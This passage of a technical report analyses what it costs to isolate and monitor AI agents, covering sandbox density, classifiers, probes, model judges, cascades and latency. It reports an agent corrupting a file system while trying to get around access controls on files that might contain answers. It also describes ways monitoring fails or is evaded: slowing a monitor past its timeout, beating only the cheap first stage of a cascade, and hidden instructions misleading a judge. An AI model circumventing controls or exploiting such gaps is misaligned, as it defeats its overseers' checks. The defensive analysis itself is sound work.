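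Sharing processor cores can also create a security risk. Many processors run two threads on each core, and these threads compete for the same caches and circuits. In DeepSeek's tests, background work on half the machine's capacity slowed a chess program's moves by 45%, mostly because of this competition. An attacker could detect a neighbour's activity from a slowdown that large, though extracting the neighbour's data is much harder. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Weissman and colleagues that found a leak between Firecracker microVMs.

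None of this work demonstrates a side-channel attack on an agent platform. Kondrashov and colleagues studied ordinary cloud functions, and the Firecracker study concerned general cloud computing. Most of the agent literature does not address such attacks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks between customers from their comparison of five sandbox products, and *SpecBox* (2026), which prepares sandboxes before agents need them, excludes malicious agents. *Cascade* (2026), by contrast, assumes that an attacker on the same machine can use side channels despite containers or microVMs.

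Still, the inference from older research is reasonable, because agent platforms use the same microVM software and the same kinds of processor. An attacker would first have to get a session on the same machine as the victim, but at less than a cent per session, thousands of attempts would cost very little.

### What neighbours can break

Incidents on agent platforms show that one agent can disrupt others, usually by accident. At DeepSeek, an agent searching every file on its system read a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another crashed the kernel when it ran attack commands in its own container instead of on their intended target. A third ran a command that prints endlessly, which added tens of gigabytes to the platform's logs. One agent corrupted a file system while trying to get around access controls on files that might contain answers.

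Density makes each of these failures worse. A crash in a shared kernel stops every container that depends on it, while a crash in a microVM's kernel normally stops only its own sandbox. DeepSeek separates users to contain such faults, even though fewer sandboxes then fit on each machine. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists density and the containment of misbehaving agents among the main bottlenecks the company faced once it was running millions of sandboxes.

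These incidents happened inside one company, where training tasks shared machines with each other. On a commercial platform, different customers would share machines, and an attacker could trigger the same failures deliberately.

### What the defences cost in density

For workloads limited by memory, refusing to share memory between customers is the most expensive of the common defences. Kondrashov and colleagues found that duplicates made up 44% of stored snapshot data, so storing snapshots without sharing takes about 1.8 times as much space as storing them with it. The increase can be larger for running machines. In the image-recognition test by Niroula and colleagues, switching off sharing more than doubled the memory that ordinary virtual machines needed.

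Sharing only public material saves most of the storage that sharing everything would. SnapShare shares a page of memory only if it exactly matches one from a source the provider has approved, such as the standard operating-system image. It keeps everything else separate, even when two customers' data are identical. This cut storage by 39% compared with no sharing and came within 6% of sharing everything. An attacker could still learn that a customer uses a particular approved library, so providers may want to exclude libraries with known flaws. A provider could approve content such as DeepSeek's shared system files. Applying AgentZip's matching to sandboxes from different customers would be riskier, because it could include private data.

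On shared cores, a provider can switch off the second thread, which *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes as a partial defence for Firecracker. Core scheduling is more flexible because it still lets two threads share a core, as long as they belong to the same group, such as one customer's tasks. DeepSeek uses it to protect urgent tasks from background work, and the chess program's slowdown fell from 45% to 17% with core scheduling. Providers therefore have a performance reason to adopt it even if they ignore side channels, but they get the security benefit only if they group tasks by customer.

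In the worst case, core scheduling leaves half the threads idle, so this defence limits the provider more as better memory reclamation makes room for more sessions. The idle threads hardly matter for nine support sessions that keep less than one processor busy, but they would matter if the provider reclaimed enough memory to run forty. If the machine's eight processors were really pairs of threads on four cores, and every session belonged to a different customer, forty sessions would run short of cores about 37% of the time, compared with 1.6% without core scheduling.

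A dedicated host is a physical machine reserved for one customer, so that customer has no neighbours. The cost per session depends on how many sessions the customer runs. A machine with 64 processors and 128 GB holds about 70 support sessions, so the shop's average of 231 would fill most of four machines. A customer running one session at a time would still pay for a whole machine, about $2.31 an hour if it is priced at eight times the smaller machine. That is nearly 60 times what the session costs on AgentCore.

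### Cheaper models make density worth more

These savings matter more to providers and customers when the model costs less. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the sandbox accounted for a far larger share of the total cost with GPT-6 Luna than with GPT-6 Sol. Sandbox spending per dollar of model spending was about 15 times higher with Luna. Most of that difference is explained by price, since Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's in Li and colleagues' price list.

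On the reference workload, halving the sandbox bill would cut the combined cost of tokens and sandbox by 1.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 and by 26% with the cheapest July 2026 model. But prices have not fallen at the top of the market, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, are the most expensive models on the list. With either of them, the sandbox would be only about 1% of the combined cost.

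Defences become relatively more expensive in the same way, so the pressure to share memory is strongest on platforms that serve cheap models. A customer comparing prices there can't easily see how many other customers are on the same machine.

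## What it costs to check an agent's actions

A sandbox limits how far an agent's mistakes can spread, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a permitted tool to refund the wrong customer. To catch that mistake, the shop has to check the action itself, before or after it happens. The methods range from a fixed rule that costs a tiny fraction of a cent to a person who reads the whole conversation.

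### Fixed rules

AgentCore checks authorisation with a service called Policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) describes Policy as intercepting every tool call at the gateway and comparing it with rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. A rule can depend on the tool, the values in the call and the user's permissions. Policy gives the same result for the same call every time, and nothing a customer writes to the agent can create an exception to the rules.

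A rule doesn't establish whether a refund is deserved, though. With a $200 limit, a $150 refund goes through even if the parcel arrived, and so do ten such refunds unless someone has also limited the total. Policy also checks only the calls that pass through the gateway, so if a program in the sandbox can reach the order database directly, the shop needs a network restriction as well.

The support agent's checks cost only $250 a month. 山本 (2026), of the Japanese cloud company Serverworks, listed the same price per check in March in *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*, but also ran into unexpected Policy charges while testing. AWS charges $0.13 per thousand tokens to translate rules from plain English into Cedar. That is over 40 times Claude Sonnet 5's input price, but a company pays it only when it writes a rule. Labour probably costs more than either charge. If an engineer is paid $15,000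 a month, one day of writing and testing rules costs about as much as three months of checks.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a small model trained to sort passages into categories such as abuse, personal data or prompt injection (text written to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions). The shop can run one on customers' messages, tool results and the agent's replies. It might catch an order note containing instructions to export the customer list, even if the agent is allowed to use the export tool. But a classifier that reads one passage at a time can miss an attack spread over several messages, and it can't check whether a parcel arrived.

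AWS and Microsoft charge for classification in blocks of up to 1,000 characters. Microsoft explains the rounding on its *content safety* price page. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs gives Microsoft's rate as $0.38 per 1,000 blocks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* costs $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month.

The support agent is assumed to produce 200 tokens of output and take in about 300 tokens of new input at each step. At four characters per token, the output is 800 characters, which rounds up to one block, and the input is about 1,200 characters, which rounds up to two. Ten steps therefore make 30 blocks.

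| Classifier | List price | Support agent, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $500 |
| AWS content filter, bought separately | $0.07 per 1,000 blocks | $2,100 |
| AWS prompt-attack filter, bought separately | $0.08 per 1,000 blocks | $2,400 |
| AWS sensitive-information filter | $0.10 per 1,000 blocks | $3,000 |
| AWS standard content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 blocks | $4,500 |
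| Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 blocks | $11,400 |

The most expensive option costs about 23 times as much as the cheapest. A little of the difference comes from rounding. A 200-character message costs as much to check as a 1,000-character one, so the shop pays for 30 blocks to check text that would fill 20.

The AWS filters are part of its Guardrails service. The two sold separately together cost the same as the standard filter, so buying separately saves money only for a customer who needs just one. A company worried mainly about prompt injection could run the prompt-attack filter on incoming text only, for $1,600 a month. AWS's word lists and pattern matching are free and are enough to find most card numbers.

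AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of the standard content filter, to the current $0.15. At the earlier rate, the shop would have paid $22,500 a month. The price also depends on location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for its European site lists about €0.26 for the same filter.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the move to probes

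Model developers also run their own classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic wrote a list of what is and is not allowed (the constitution), generated synthetic examples from it, and trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen replies. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews such safeguards, reports that the 2025 version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

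In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic estimated the extra cost by counting the tokens that each classifier would read and write for 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai. The input classifier writes one token, and the output classifier writes none because it produces a score directly. Nearly all the cost therefore comes from a second model reading text that Claude has already read or written.

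A probe avoids this second reading. While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the text. Suppose a model has 80 layers with 8,000 activations each, and performs 100 billion multiplications per token. A probe on every layer would add 640,000, less than a thousandth of one percent.

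Anthropic's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a linear probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a small separate classifier, one version of which is built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, which helps when the reply looks harmless alone, such as when the prompt has defined a code word. The system then averages the classifier's score with the probe's. Anthropic tested every system with it set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The probe alone resisted attacks nearly as well as the separate classifiers, and the combination resisted them better at lower cost.

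*Exstill* estimates the new system's overhead at roughly 1% of computing, based on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If the separate classifier used as much computing per exchange as the 2025 pair, a 1% overhead would mean it read about 4% of the traffic.

The two overhead figures are not strictly comparable. A classifier of fixed size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model, so part of the fall may come from a difference in the models being protected. The refusal figures aren't strictly comparable either, because one is an increase over the model's usual refusals and the other is a share of harmless queries. Even so, the design probably accounts for much of an improvement this large. If a seller raised its token prices in proportion to the overhead, 23.7% would add about $44,400 a month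 to the shop's Sonnet 5 bill, and 1% would add $1,875.

In the system Google DeepMind developed for Gemini, a probe decides most cases and passes about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller language model. According to *Exstill*, this gives better results than using Flash on everything, at roughly 2% of the cost. Reading 8% of inputs would cost at least 8% as much as reading them all if they were of average length, so either the inputs passed to Flash were about a quarter of that length or the two figures come from different settings.

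Google DeepMind had the most trouble getting probes trained on short inputs to work on long ones. This matters for agents because their transcripts can run to well over 100,000 tokens.

More complicated probes bring modest gains. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested a probe that adds terms to its calculation only when the simpler version is uncertain. On Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, this probe often matched the full version's accuracy while using slightly more computing than a linear probe. Replacing a linear probe with one that also multiplies activations together changed the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by between −0.7 and +1.6 points across the models and tests.

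Only a party with access to a model's activations can use a probe. Anthropic has that access for Claude and Google has it for Gemini, while a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can build its own probe. The shop receives only text when it calls Claude through AWS. It benefits from Anthropic's probe and isn't charged separately for it, but Anthropic trained that probe to detect jailbreaks, so the probe can't be expected to catch an undeserved refund.

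### Model judges

A judge can compare the agent's reply with the order record, the shop's refund rules and the customer's earlier messages, so it can catch a refund for a parcel that the courier had already marked as delivered. But it has only the trace to work from, so if a tool reports that a refund succeeded when it failed, the judge will probably accept the report. A judge also reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so an instruction hidden in an email could mislead both.

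AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) lists 13 built-in judges for response quality, safety, task completion and tool use. For each one, AWS charges $0.50 per 1,000 jobs, $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. One of its examples has 12,000 tokens of conversation and a 150-token verdict:

- Job: $0.50 ÷ 1,000 = $0.0005
- Input: 12,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0024
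- Output: 150 × $1.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00015

The total is about $0.003. The support agent's finished transcript is shorter, at about 7,700 tokens, and costs $0.0022 to judge, or $2,200 a month. AWS's standard content filter would cost twice as much on the same sessions, though it is less capable than the judge. Running all 13 judges on every full session would cost about $28,500 a month.

Another example on the same price list, for a health-coaching agent, uses rates of $1.80 and $9.00, exactly nine times those in the table. The most likely explanation is that AWS lowered the price without updating the example, though it does not appear to have announced a cut. A surcharge for batch jobs can't explain the difference, because AWS states that online, on-demand and batch evaluations cost the same. At the higher rates, judging the support agent would cost about $15,700 a month, so a buyer should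 first confirm the rate on a small test bill.

A company can also supply its own judge. Having Claude Sonnet 5 read the support transcript once costs $0.0254 in tokens, which comes to $25,350 a month. That is 14% of the agent's own token cost if the agent also runs on Sonnet 5. If the agent runs on the cheapest July 2026 model, the same judge would cost over four times as much as the agent's tokens.

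AWS's live monitoring limits costs by evaluating only a sample of sessions. A 10% sample works well for measuring how often an agent makes a common mistake, but it has a 90% chance of missing a single session that involves a serious theft. By contrast, *Exstill* reports that OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour in all external use of its Astra model that involves tools, and that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

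### The cost of rereading

A judge that reads only the finished transcript cannot stop anything. To catch a problem while the session is still running, the shop may want a verdict after every step, and then the judge has to read the earlier steps again each time. If every step adds a tokens, the judge reads a tokens after the first step, 2a after the second and so on, up to na. The total is

a + 2a + … + na = a · n(n + 1)/2

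If an agent takes *n* steps of *a* tokens each, reading the whole transcript once at the end takes *na* tokens. Judging every step, rereading the transcript so far each time, takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as many, which is 5.5 times for ten steps and 50.5 times for a hundred.

The support agent's ratio is higher than 5.5 because its transcript begins with 3,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, which the judge reads every time. Ten readings total 54,500 tokens, about 7.1 times as many as a single final reading. Using AWS's built-in judge with a separate job for each step raises the monthly price from $2,200 to about $17,400. With Sonnet 5 as the judge, checking the agent would cost about as much as running it.

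Caching, the discount that sellers give on repeated text, makes most of this cheaper. AWS lists GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, at $0.22 per million input tokens, $0.275 for text it stores for reuse and $0.022 for text it reads from storage. The stored text therefore costs 1.25 times the normal price once and a tenth of it after that. Relative to one ordinary reading at the end, n readings cost

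1.25 + 0.1 · (n − 1)/2

For the support agent, caching cuts Luna's input cost from $0.0120 to $0.0031 a session. The discount applies only if the beginning of the text stays identical, so the judge's instructions must come first and new steps must go at the end. AWS lists no caching discount for its built-in judges.

Alternatively, the judge can write a short note after each step, then read its notes instead of the old steps. The table assumes 500-token steps, 20-token notes, and output that costs five times as much as input. It includes the cost of the reading and the notes, but not the judge's verdicts.

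| Method | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at the end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full rereading after every step | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Rereading with caching | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Reading notes and the newest step | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Having the judge read notes on each step is cheapest for long sessions, but notes lose detail. An agent might read a suspicious address at step 3 and send customer records there at step 60. If the note for step 3 left out the address, the judge couldn't connect the two steps. A probe adds little cost because it uses activations that the main model has to compute anyway.

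### Cheap checks first, expensive checks second

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that look suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a quick test rejected most of the picture before slower tests examined the rest. If the cheap check costs c₁ and flags a share f of sessions, and the expensive check costs c₂, the average cost per session is

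c₁ + f · c₂

The last check in a cascade can be a person, who can read the transcript and also look up the order or phone the courier. AWS charges $0.21 per completed human task in its model evaluation service, and the customer supplies the reviewers. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs three minutes per session, each review costs $1.71, including the AWS fee. Reviewing every session would take 50,000 hours a month, the work of about 300 full-time employees, and cost nine times as much as the agent's Sonnet 5 tokens.

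Suppose one session in 1,000 has a real problem, which comes to 1,000 problem sessions a month. The shop first screens every transcript with GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, a small safety classifier from OpenAI that costs $0.07 per million input tokens on AWS. It catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sessions. Sonnet 5 then reads the flagged sessions, catching 90% of the problems among them and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. People review whatever Sonnet 5 flags. These error rates are assumptions to show the arithmetic, while the token prices come from AWS.

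- Safeguard reads 1,000,000 sessions for $569 and flags 50,850, of which 900 have a real problem.
- Sonnet 5 reads those for $1,289 and flags 1,809, of which 810 have a real problem.
- People review the 1,809 for $3,093.

The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | Problems found | Human reviews | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard wrongly flags 5%, then Sonnet 5 | 810 | 1,809 | $4,950 |
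| Safeguard wrongly flags 10%, then Sonnet 5 | 855 | 2,853 | $8,000 |
| Sonnet 5 reads every session | 900 | 20,880 | $61,050 |
| People review every session | Up to 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,710,000 |

The 10% row assumes that Safeguard catches 95% of the problems at a more sensitive setting. The extra 45 problems cost about $68 each to find. Dropping Safeguard and sending everything to Sonnet 5 finds 90 more problems than the original cascade, at about $620 for each additional one. That is too much to spend to catch a wrong $30 refund, but it might be worth it to catch the theft of a customer's account.

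Sonnet 5 reads only the sessions that Safeguard flags, so the cascade catches 81% of problems even though each model catches 90% of those it reads. An attacker needs to get past only Safeguard, the cheaper model. The two models may also make the same mistakes. If Sonnet 5 tends to flag the same harmless sessions that Safeguard wrongly flags, more than 2% of those sessions will reach the reviewers, and human review will cost more. The shop can measure this by also sending Sonnet 5 a random sample of unflagged sessions. A thousand of them would cost about $25.

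### What false alarms cost

In the cascade above, 999 of the 1,809 human reviews are false alarms, which cost the shop about $1,700 a month. False alarms are more expensive when a check blocks the session automatically, because the customer then has to get help some other way. Suppose each blocked customer goes to a human support agent, which costs the shop $5. False alarms would cost $19,000 a month at the 0.38% refusal increase of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, applied once per session, and $2,500 at the newer system's 0.05%. AWS's standard content filter would cost more in false alarms than in fees if it wrongly blocked more than 0.09% of sessions.

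False alarms add up when a check runs repeatedly. A check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, run after each of ten steps, would wrongly stop about 1% of sessions if its errors were independent. With a hundred steps, it would stop nearly 10%. A classifier that rarely interrupts chatbot users can make a long-running agent unusable, and the agent's owner may respond by switching the classifier off.

Fixed rules also produce false alarms. A $200 refund limit, for example, blocks the refund of a customer who is owed $250. After a denial, the agent needs at least one more model step to explain the denial or try something else. With Sonnet 5, that step costs about $0.027, over a thousand times the price of the check.

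The rarer a problem is, the more false alarms a check raises for each real one. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a month and one in 100,000 contains an attack. A check that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions will raise about nine real alarms a month and 1,000 false ones. Reviewers who see more than a hundred harmless cases for each real one may stop reading closely. Google Cloud lets Model Armor customers adjust how confident the classifier must be before it acts. Requiring more confidence reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

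The shop can also make each false alarm cheaper by responding less drastically. If the agent asks the customer to confirm an unusual refund, a false alarm costs about three cents in tokens instead of $5 for a human agent. Confirmation works when the agent has misunderstood an honest customer, but it fails when the person confirming is the attacker, so the shop would still want a person to review a change of bank details.

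## What delay costs

When a shop asks a person to review a change of bank details, the agent has to wait for that person to answer. Automatic checks can also delay the agent, though usually for seconds rather than minutes. The delay a check adds depends on whether it runs before the action, alongside the model's output or after the action.

### Before, alongside or after

A check that runs before an action holds the tool call until it reaches a decision. It can prevent harm, but it adds its full running time to the session. AgentCore's Policy is a check of this kind. According to AWS, once a company attaches it to a gateway, it blocks every call that no rule allows. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar check for agents built in Copilot Studio, in which Microsoft's Defender security software allows or blocks each action before it runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways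 to record and verify what agents do, lists questions for this stage, such as whether the user wanted the action and whether sensitive values came from a trusted source.

A check alongside the output runs while the model is still writing. If the check takes t seconds and the model needs m seconds, the extra wait is

max(0, t − m)

A 1.5-second check on a customer's message adds no delay if it runs alongside a three-second model call. OpenAI's software kit for building agents checks users' messages this way by default, but according to its documentation, the agent may already have run tools by the time the check fails. OpenAI recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent is too risky or expensive. A harness could also let the model write during the check and hold back only the tool call, as TideSand's proxy does for scheduling. A check on the tool call itself still adds delay,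 because it can't start until the model has written the call.

A check after the action reads the trace. It adds no waiting and can only detect harm.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks the whole session just before the agent's final reply, because checking every tool call would noticeably slow the interaction. This check can stop a reply that reveals another customer's address, but it comes too late to stop a refund the agent issued three steps earlier.

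### How the time adds up

For checks that block the agent, the extra time is

added time = steps × share of steps checked × time per check

| Check | 10 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule taking 5 ms, on every step | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| Judge taking 1–2 s, on every step | 10–20 s | 200–400 s |
| Judge taking 1–2 s, on 5% of steps | 0.5–1 s | 10–20 s |

A rule is fast enough to run on every step. Running a judge on each one could add more than six minutes to a long task, so the delay depends heavily on the share of steps the judge checks.

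*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) measures a system that sends only a small share of actions to a slow judge. The system ignores calls that only read data and checks actions that change something, about two per task. A small classifier first looks at the sequence of calls and where each value came from, then a list of known values settles some of the remaining cases. These two stages take under 10 ms per task. The judge reviews only the 3.1% of actions that are still unclear, taking 1.2 seconds per action. This adds an average of 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge reviewed all of them.

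The full system was faster and lost little accuracy on the main benchmark. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and let through 96.4% of legitimate tasks, while the judge alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, blocked 95.4% and let through 98.0%. But the classifier had been trained on similar tasks. On two benchmarks it had not been trained on, the system let through only 64.4% of legitimate tasks. A shop that adds new tools every month could therefore respond to customers two seconds faster but block many of their legitimate requests.

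### Measured delays

*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured how long fixed checks took inside a product that prepares quarterly reports. *StepGuard* (2026) tested a small language model that judges every tool call. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), Chen, Hu and Wang built another such model and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety classifier.

| What the agent waits for | Time | Measured by |
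|---|---|---|
| New connection through gVisor | 2–5 ms | *Caging the Agents* |
| Check for sensitive data | 3.7 ms | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
| Writing an audit record | 6.3 ms | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
| Llama Guard 3 | 150 ms | Chen and colleagues |
| StepGuard | 600 ms | *StepGuard* |
| Agent-Sentry's judge | 1,200 ms | Sequeira and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry | 1,570 ms | Chen and colleagues |
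| One call to the agent's own model | 500–3,000 ms | *Caging the Agents* |

Starting a microVM adds a delay in the same range, up to about a second in the *Nanvix* tests, but only once per support session.

The hardware differs between these tests, so small gaps in the table mean little. But Chen and colleagues ran Safety Sentry and Llama Guard on the same type of graphics chip, so the length of the answer probably explains most of the difference in delay between those two. Llama Guard writes about 3 tokens, which give only a verdict. Safety Sentry writes 78, including a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. The extra 75 tokens took 1.42 seconds, or about 19 ms each. Safety Sentry's decision appears before its written reason is complete, so a harness could shorten the wait by releasing an approved action at that point.

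Percentages are harder to compare. StepGuard took up 7% of total task time, while Safety Sentry added 42% to the agent's own time. Safety Sentry is slower, but its agent was also much faster, taking 3.75 seconds per step against roughly eight seconds per tool call in the StepGuard tests. A guard that adds a small percentage delay today will add a larger one if the agent's model speeds up and the guard doesn't.

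Some platforms limit how long a check may take. Copilot Studio gives an outside monitor one second to answer, and Microsoft states that the agent assumes approval if no answer arrives. Pangea, a security company whose product connects to Copilot Studio's monitoring interface, says the customer chooses what happens after a timeout. The average call to Safety Sentry or Agent-Sentry's judge would miss the deadline. If the agent proceeds after a timeout, the customer would pay for verdicts that arrive too late to stop the action, and an attacker might try to slow the monitor down. An outage at the monitoring company would stop the agent's work if timeouts block actions instead.

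### What a few seconds cost

Putting a 1.5-second judge in front of all ten steps would add 15 seconds to each of the shop's sessions. If the sandbox holds its peak of 2.5 GB throughout, the extra memory costs about $176 a month at AWS's rates. Under wall-clock billing, the shop would also pay for the idle processor, bringing the total to about $379. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly $17,400 a month that AWS would charge for its built-in judge to read every step.

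The shop also needs 2.5% more sandboxes running at once, about six on top of the average of 231. The delay reduces throughput more for an agent that never waits for people. At 3.75 seconds per step, a 200-step task takes 12.5 minutes. The judge increases that to 17.5 minutes, so each sandbox completes 29% fewer tasks a day.

Customers who give up on the AI agent probably cost more than either. If the extra wait leads one customer in a thousand to contact a human agent instead, at the $5 per case assumed earlier, the shop pays $5,000 a month, or 28 times the memory charge at AWS. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, and a shop would have to measure its own by adding the delay to some sessions and comparing how many customers leave with and without it.

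### Ten minutes for a human approval

Waiting for a person's approval ties up the sandbox for much longer than waiting for a judge. In OpenAI's kit, a developer can mark a tool such as order cancellation as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run pauses until a person accepts or rejects the call. The table gives the cost of a ten-minute pause for the support agent, starting from its 2.5 GB peak.

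| What happens to the sandbox | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock billing, left running | $0.0152 |
| Active billing, all memory stays in use | $0.0070 |
| Active billing, memory falls to 1 GB after 120 seconds | $0.0037 |
| Active billing, session stops after one idle minute | Under $0.001 |
| Wall-clock billing, paused at once | Under $0.0001 |

Left running, the sandbox costs at least twice as much under wall-clock billing. Pausing it reverses the order.

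A customer can set an AgentCore session to stop after anywhere from 60 seconds to eight hours of inactivity, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. By default, the agent loses its memory and files when the session stops. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announces a preview feature that keeps up to 1 GB of files for 14 days of inactivity. The harness can therefore write the conversation to a file before the session stops and reload it once the approver answers.

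The harness also has to end its current request before it waits for approval. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a session is active while it is processing a request, so a harness that holds the request open could keep the sandbox running until the eight-hour limit. That would cost up to $0.34, or $0.73 under wall-clock billing. If the harness ends the request without saving its work, it loses that work when approval takes longer than the default 15-minute idle limit.

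Reviewers' time costs far more than keeping sandboxes waiting. If 1% of sessions need approval, the sandboxes' waiting time costs at most $152 a month under wall-clock billing and $70 under active billing. If each approval takes three minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, it costs $1.50, or $15,000 a month in total.

The shop should therefore try to reduce the number of approvals. Safety Sentry classifies each action as one to carry out, ask a person about or refuse. In tests, it asked about 5% of the actions it should have carried out, and carried out 5% of those it should have asked about. On an email service absent from its training data, those rates rose to 16% and 8%. If the support agent's ten tool calls were all safe, even the 5% rate would produce about half a million unnecessary questions a month.

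Chen and colleagues also warn that routine interruptions train people to approve even the most important alerts without much thought. Their model acts without asking only when its confidence passes an adjustable threshold, and changing that threshold doesn't affect refusals. In their tests, the best balance required a much stricter threshold for a password manager than for a ticketing system. Still, the shop would do better to skip the model for order lookups and use it only for actions where a mistake would do serious damage.

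### Blocking only what the shop cannot undo

Checking before an action is worth more than checking afterwards only if the early check avoids a loss that the later one can't recover. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, q the share of errors that the check catches, and L the loss that remains if the shop catches the same error later. The advantage of checking first is

p × q × L

Suppose one $150 refund in a thousand is wrong and the judge catches 90% of errors. If the money would be gone before a later review, checking first saves an average of 13.5 cents per refund. If the shop could still cancel the refund for $1 of staff time, checking first saves less than a tenth of a cent. If the judge also wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless calls at $5 each, checking first costs about half a cent per refund, nearly all of it from these false alarms and the rest from customers who leave. So the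 shop should check a refund before paying it if it couldn't recover the money, and review it later if it could.

For the support agent, this gives roughly the following arrangement.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Afterwards |
| Edit a support ticket | Yes, if it keeps old versions | Afterwards |
| Issue a refund | Until the payment leaves | Fixed limit first, judge while the payment is queued |
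| Email a customer | No | Before sending |
| Delete an account | Only from a backup | Before, unless a backup exists |
| Change bank details | Yes, but not payments already sent | Person approves first |

Someone has to write this list, because a general text classifier won't supply it. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete every file depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the deletion is permanent. The fixed rules add only milliseconds, so they can run on every call. If only two of the ten calls have to wait for a judge, the added delay falls from 15 seconds to three.

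### Making more actions reversible

The shop can shorten the list of actions to block by making more actions reversible. Sandlock, the lightweight sandbox by Wang and Zheng, can redirect an agent's file changes to a separate layer, where the owner can preview them and then commit or discard them. An agent could then edit fifty files without a blocking check and wait for one review at the end.

Snapshots cover running programs as well as files, but they take time too. Saving a self-hosted E2B sandbox took 1.07 seconds in the *DeltaBox* tests, so a snapshot before each of ten steps would add nearly 11 seconds, about as much as a judge that takes one second per step. Li and colleagues' TideSand avoids most of this wait by saving the sandbox while the model generates its next reply. The saved copies and repeated work used less than 2% of processor time, but TideSand saves copies for only a few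 calls. Saving before every risky step might use more.

Neither method can recall a message that has left the sandbox. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the owner commits the agent's work, but they have not built this. The shop can do something similar by holding each refund in its own payment system for an hour. The agent tells the customer at once that the refund is on its way, the sandbox closes, and the judge has an hour to find a problem. This moves the delay from the conversation to the payment, where an extra hour bothers few people. Holding an action doesn't work when the agent needs its result for the next step, such as a confirmation number from a courier.

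An agent in a restored sandbox may repeat a refund, so the payment system should also give each refund a unique number and reject repeats.

### When a later review comes too late

The main objection to reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is that the harm may already be done, and even a perfect review could not reverse it. *Caging the Agents* recounts a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to them. In another case, a person using a false identity got an agent to send damaging claims to its entire mailing list.

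The objection applies to disclosing private data, sending messages, paying into an account that the recipient can empty, and deleting the only copy of something. It applies much less to draft replies, ticket edits and files inside a sandbox. Reading data is an awkward case because a lookup does no damage until the data reach the wrong person. The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* therefore lets its agents send data only to a fixed list of network destinations. This can stop a leak to an unknown server without a judge checking every lookup, but it can't stop an agent from giving the data to the wrong customer through an approved channel.

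Reversible errors can also pile up before anyone reviews them. Suppose the agent issues 100,000 refunds a month and a faulty instruction makes each one $20 too high. Overpayments could reach about $67,000 before a daily review, compared with about $2,800 before an hourly one. If the refund queue holds payments for only an hour, most of that $67,000 will be gone before the daily review.

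## What it costs to keep records

A daily review can trace overpaid refunds to a faulty instruction only if the shop still has a copy of that instruction. Keeping records is almost free in AWS's price example, but the log in that example has too little detail to explain many incidents.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a customer complains that a $150 refund went to someone else. The payment system shows that the support agent issued it. The cause might be a false order number from an impostor, a wrong record from the database or a model that mixed up two orders. An investigator needs more of the trace to tell which of these happened.

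| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Text sent to the model, with its instructions | Whether it contained a false claim or a hidden command |
| Model's output | What the agent requested and what it told the customer |
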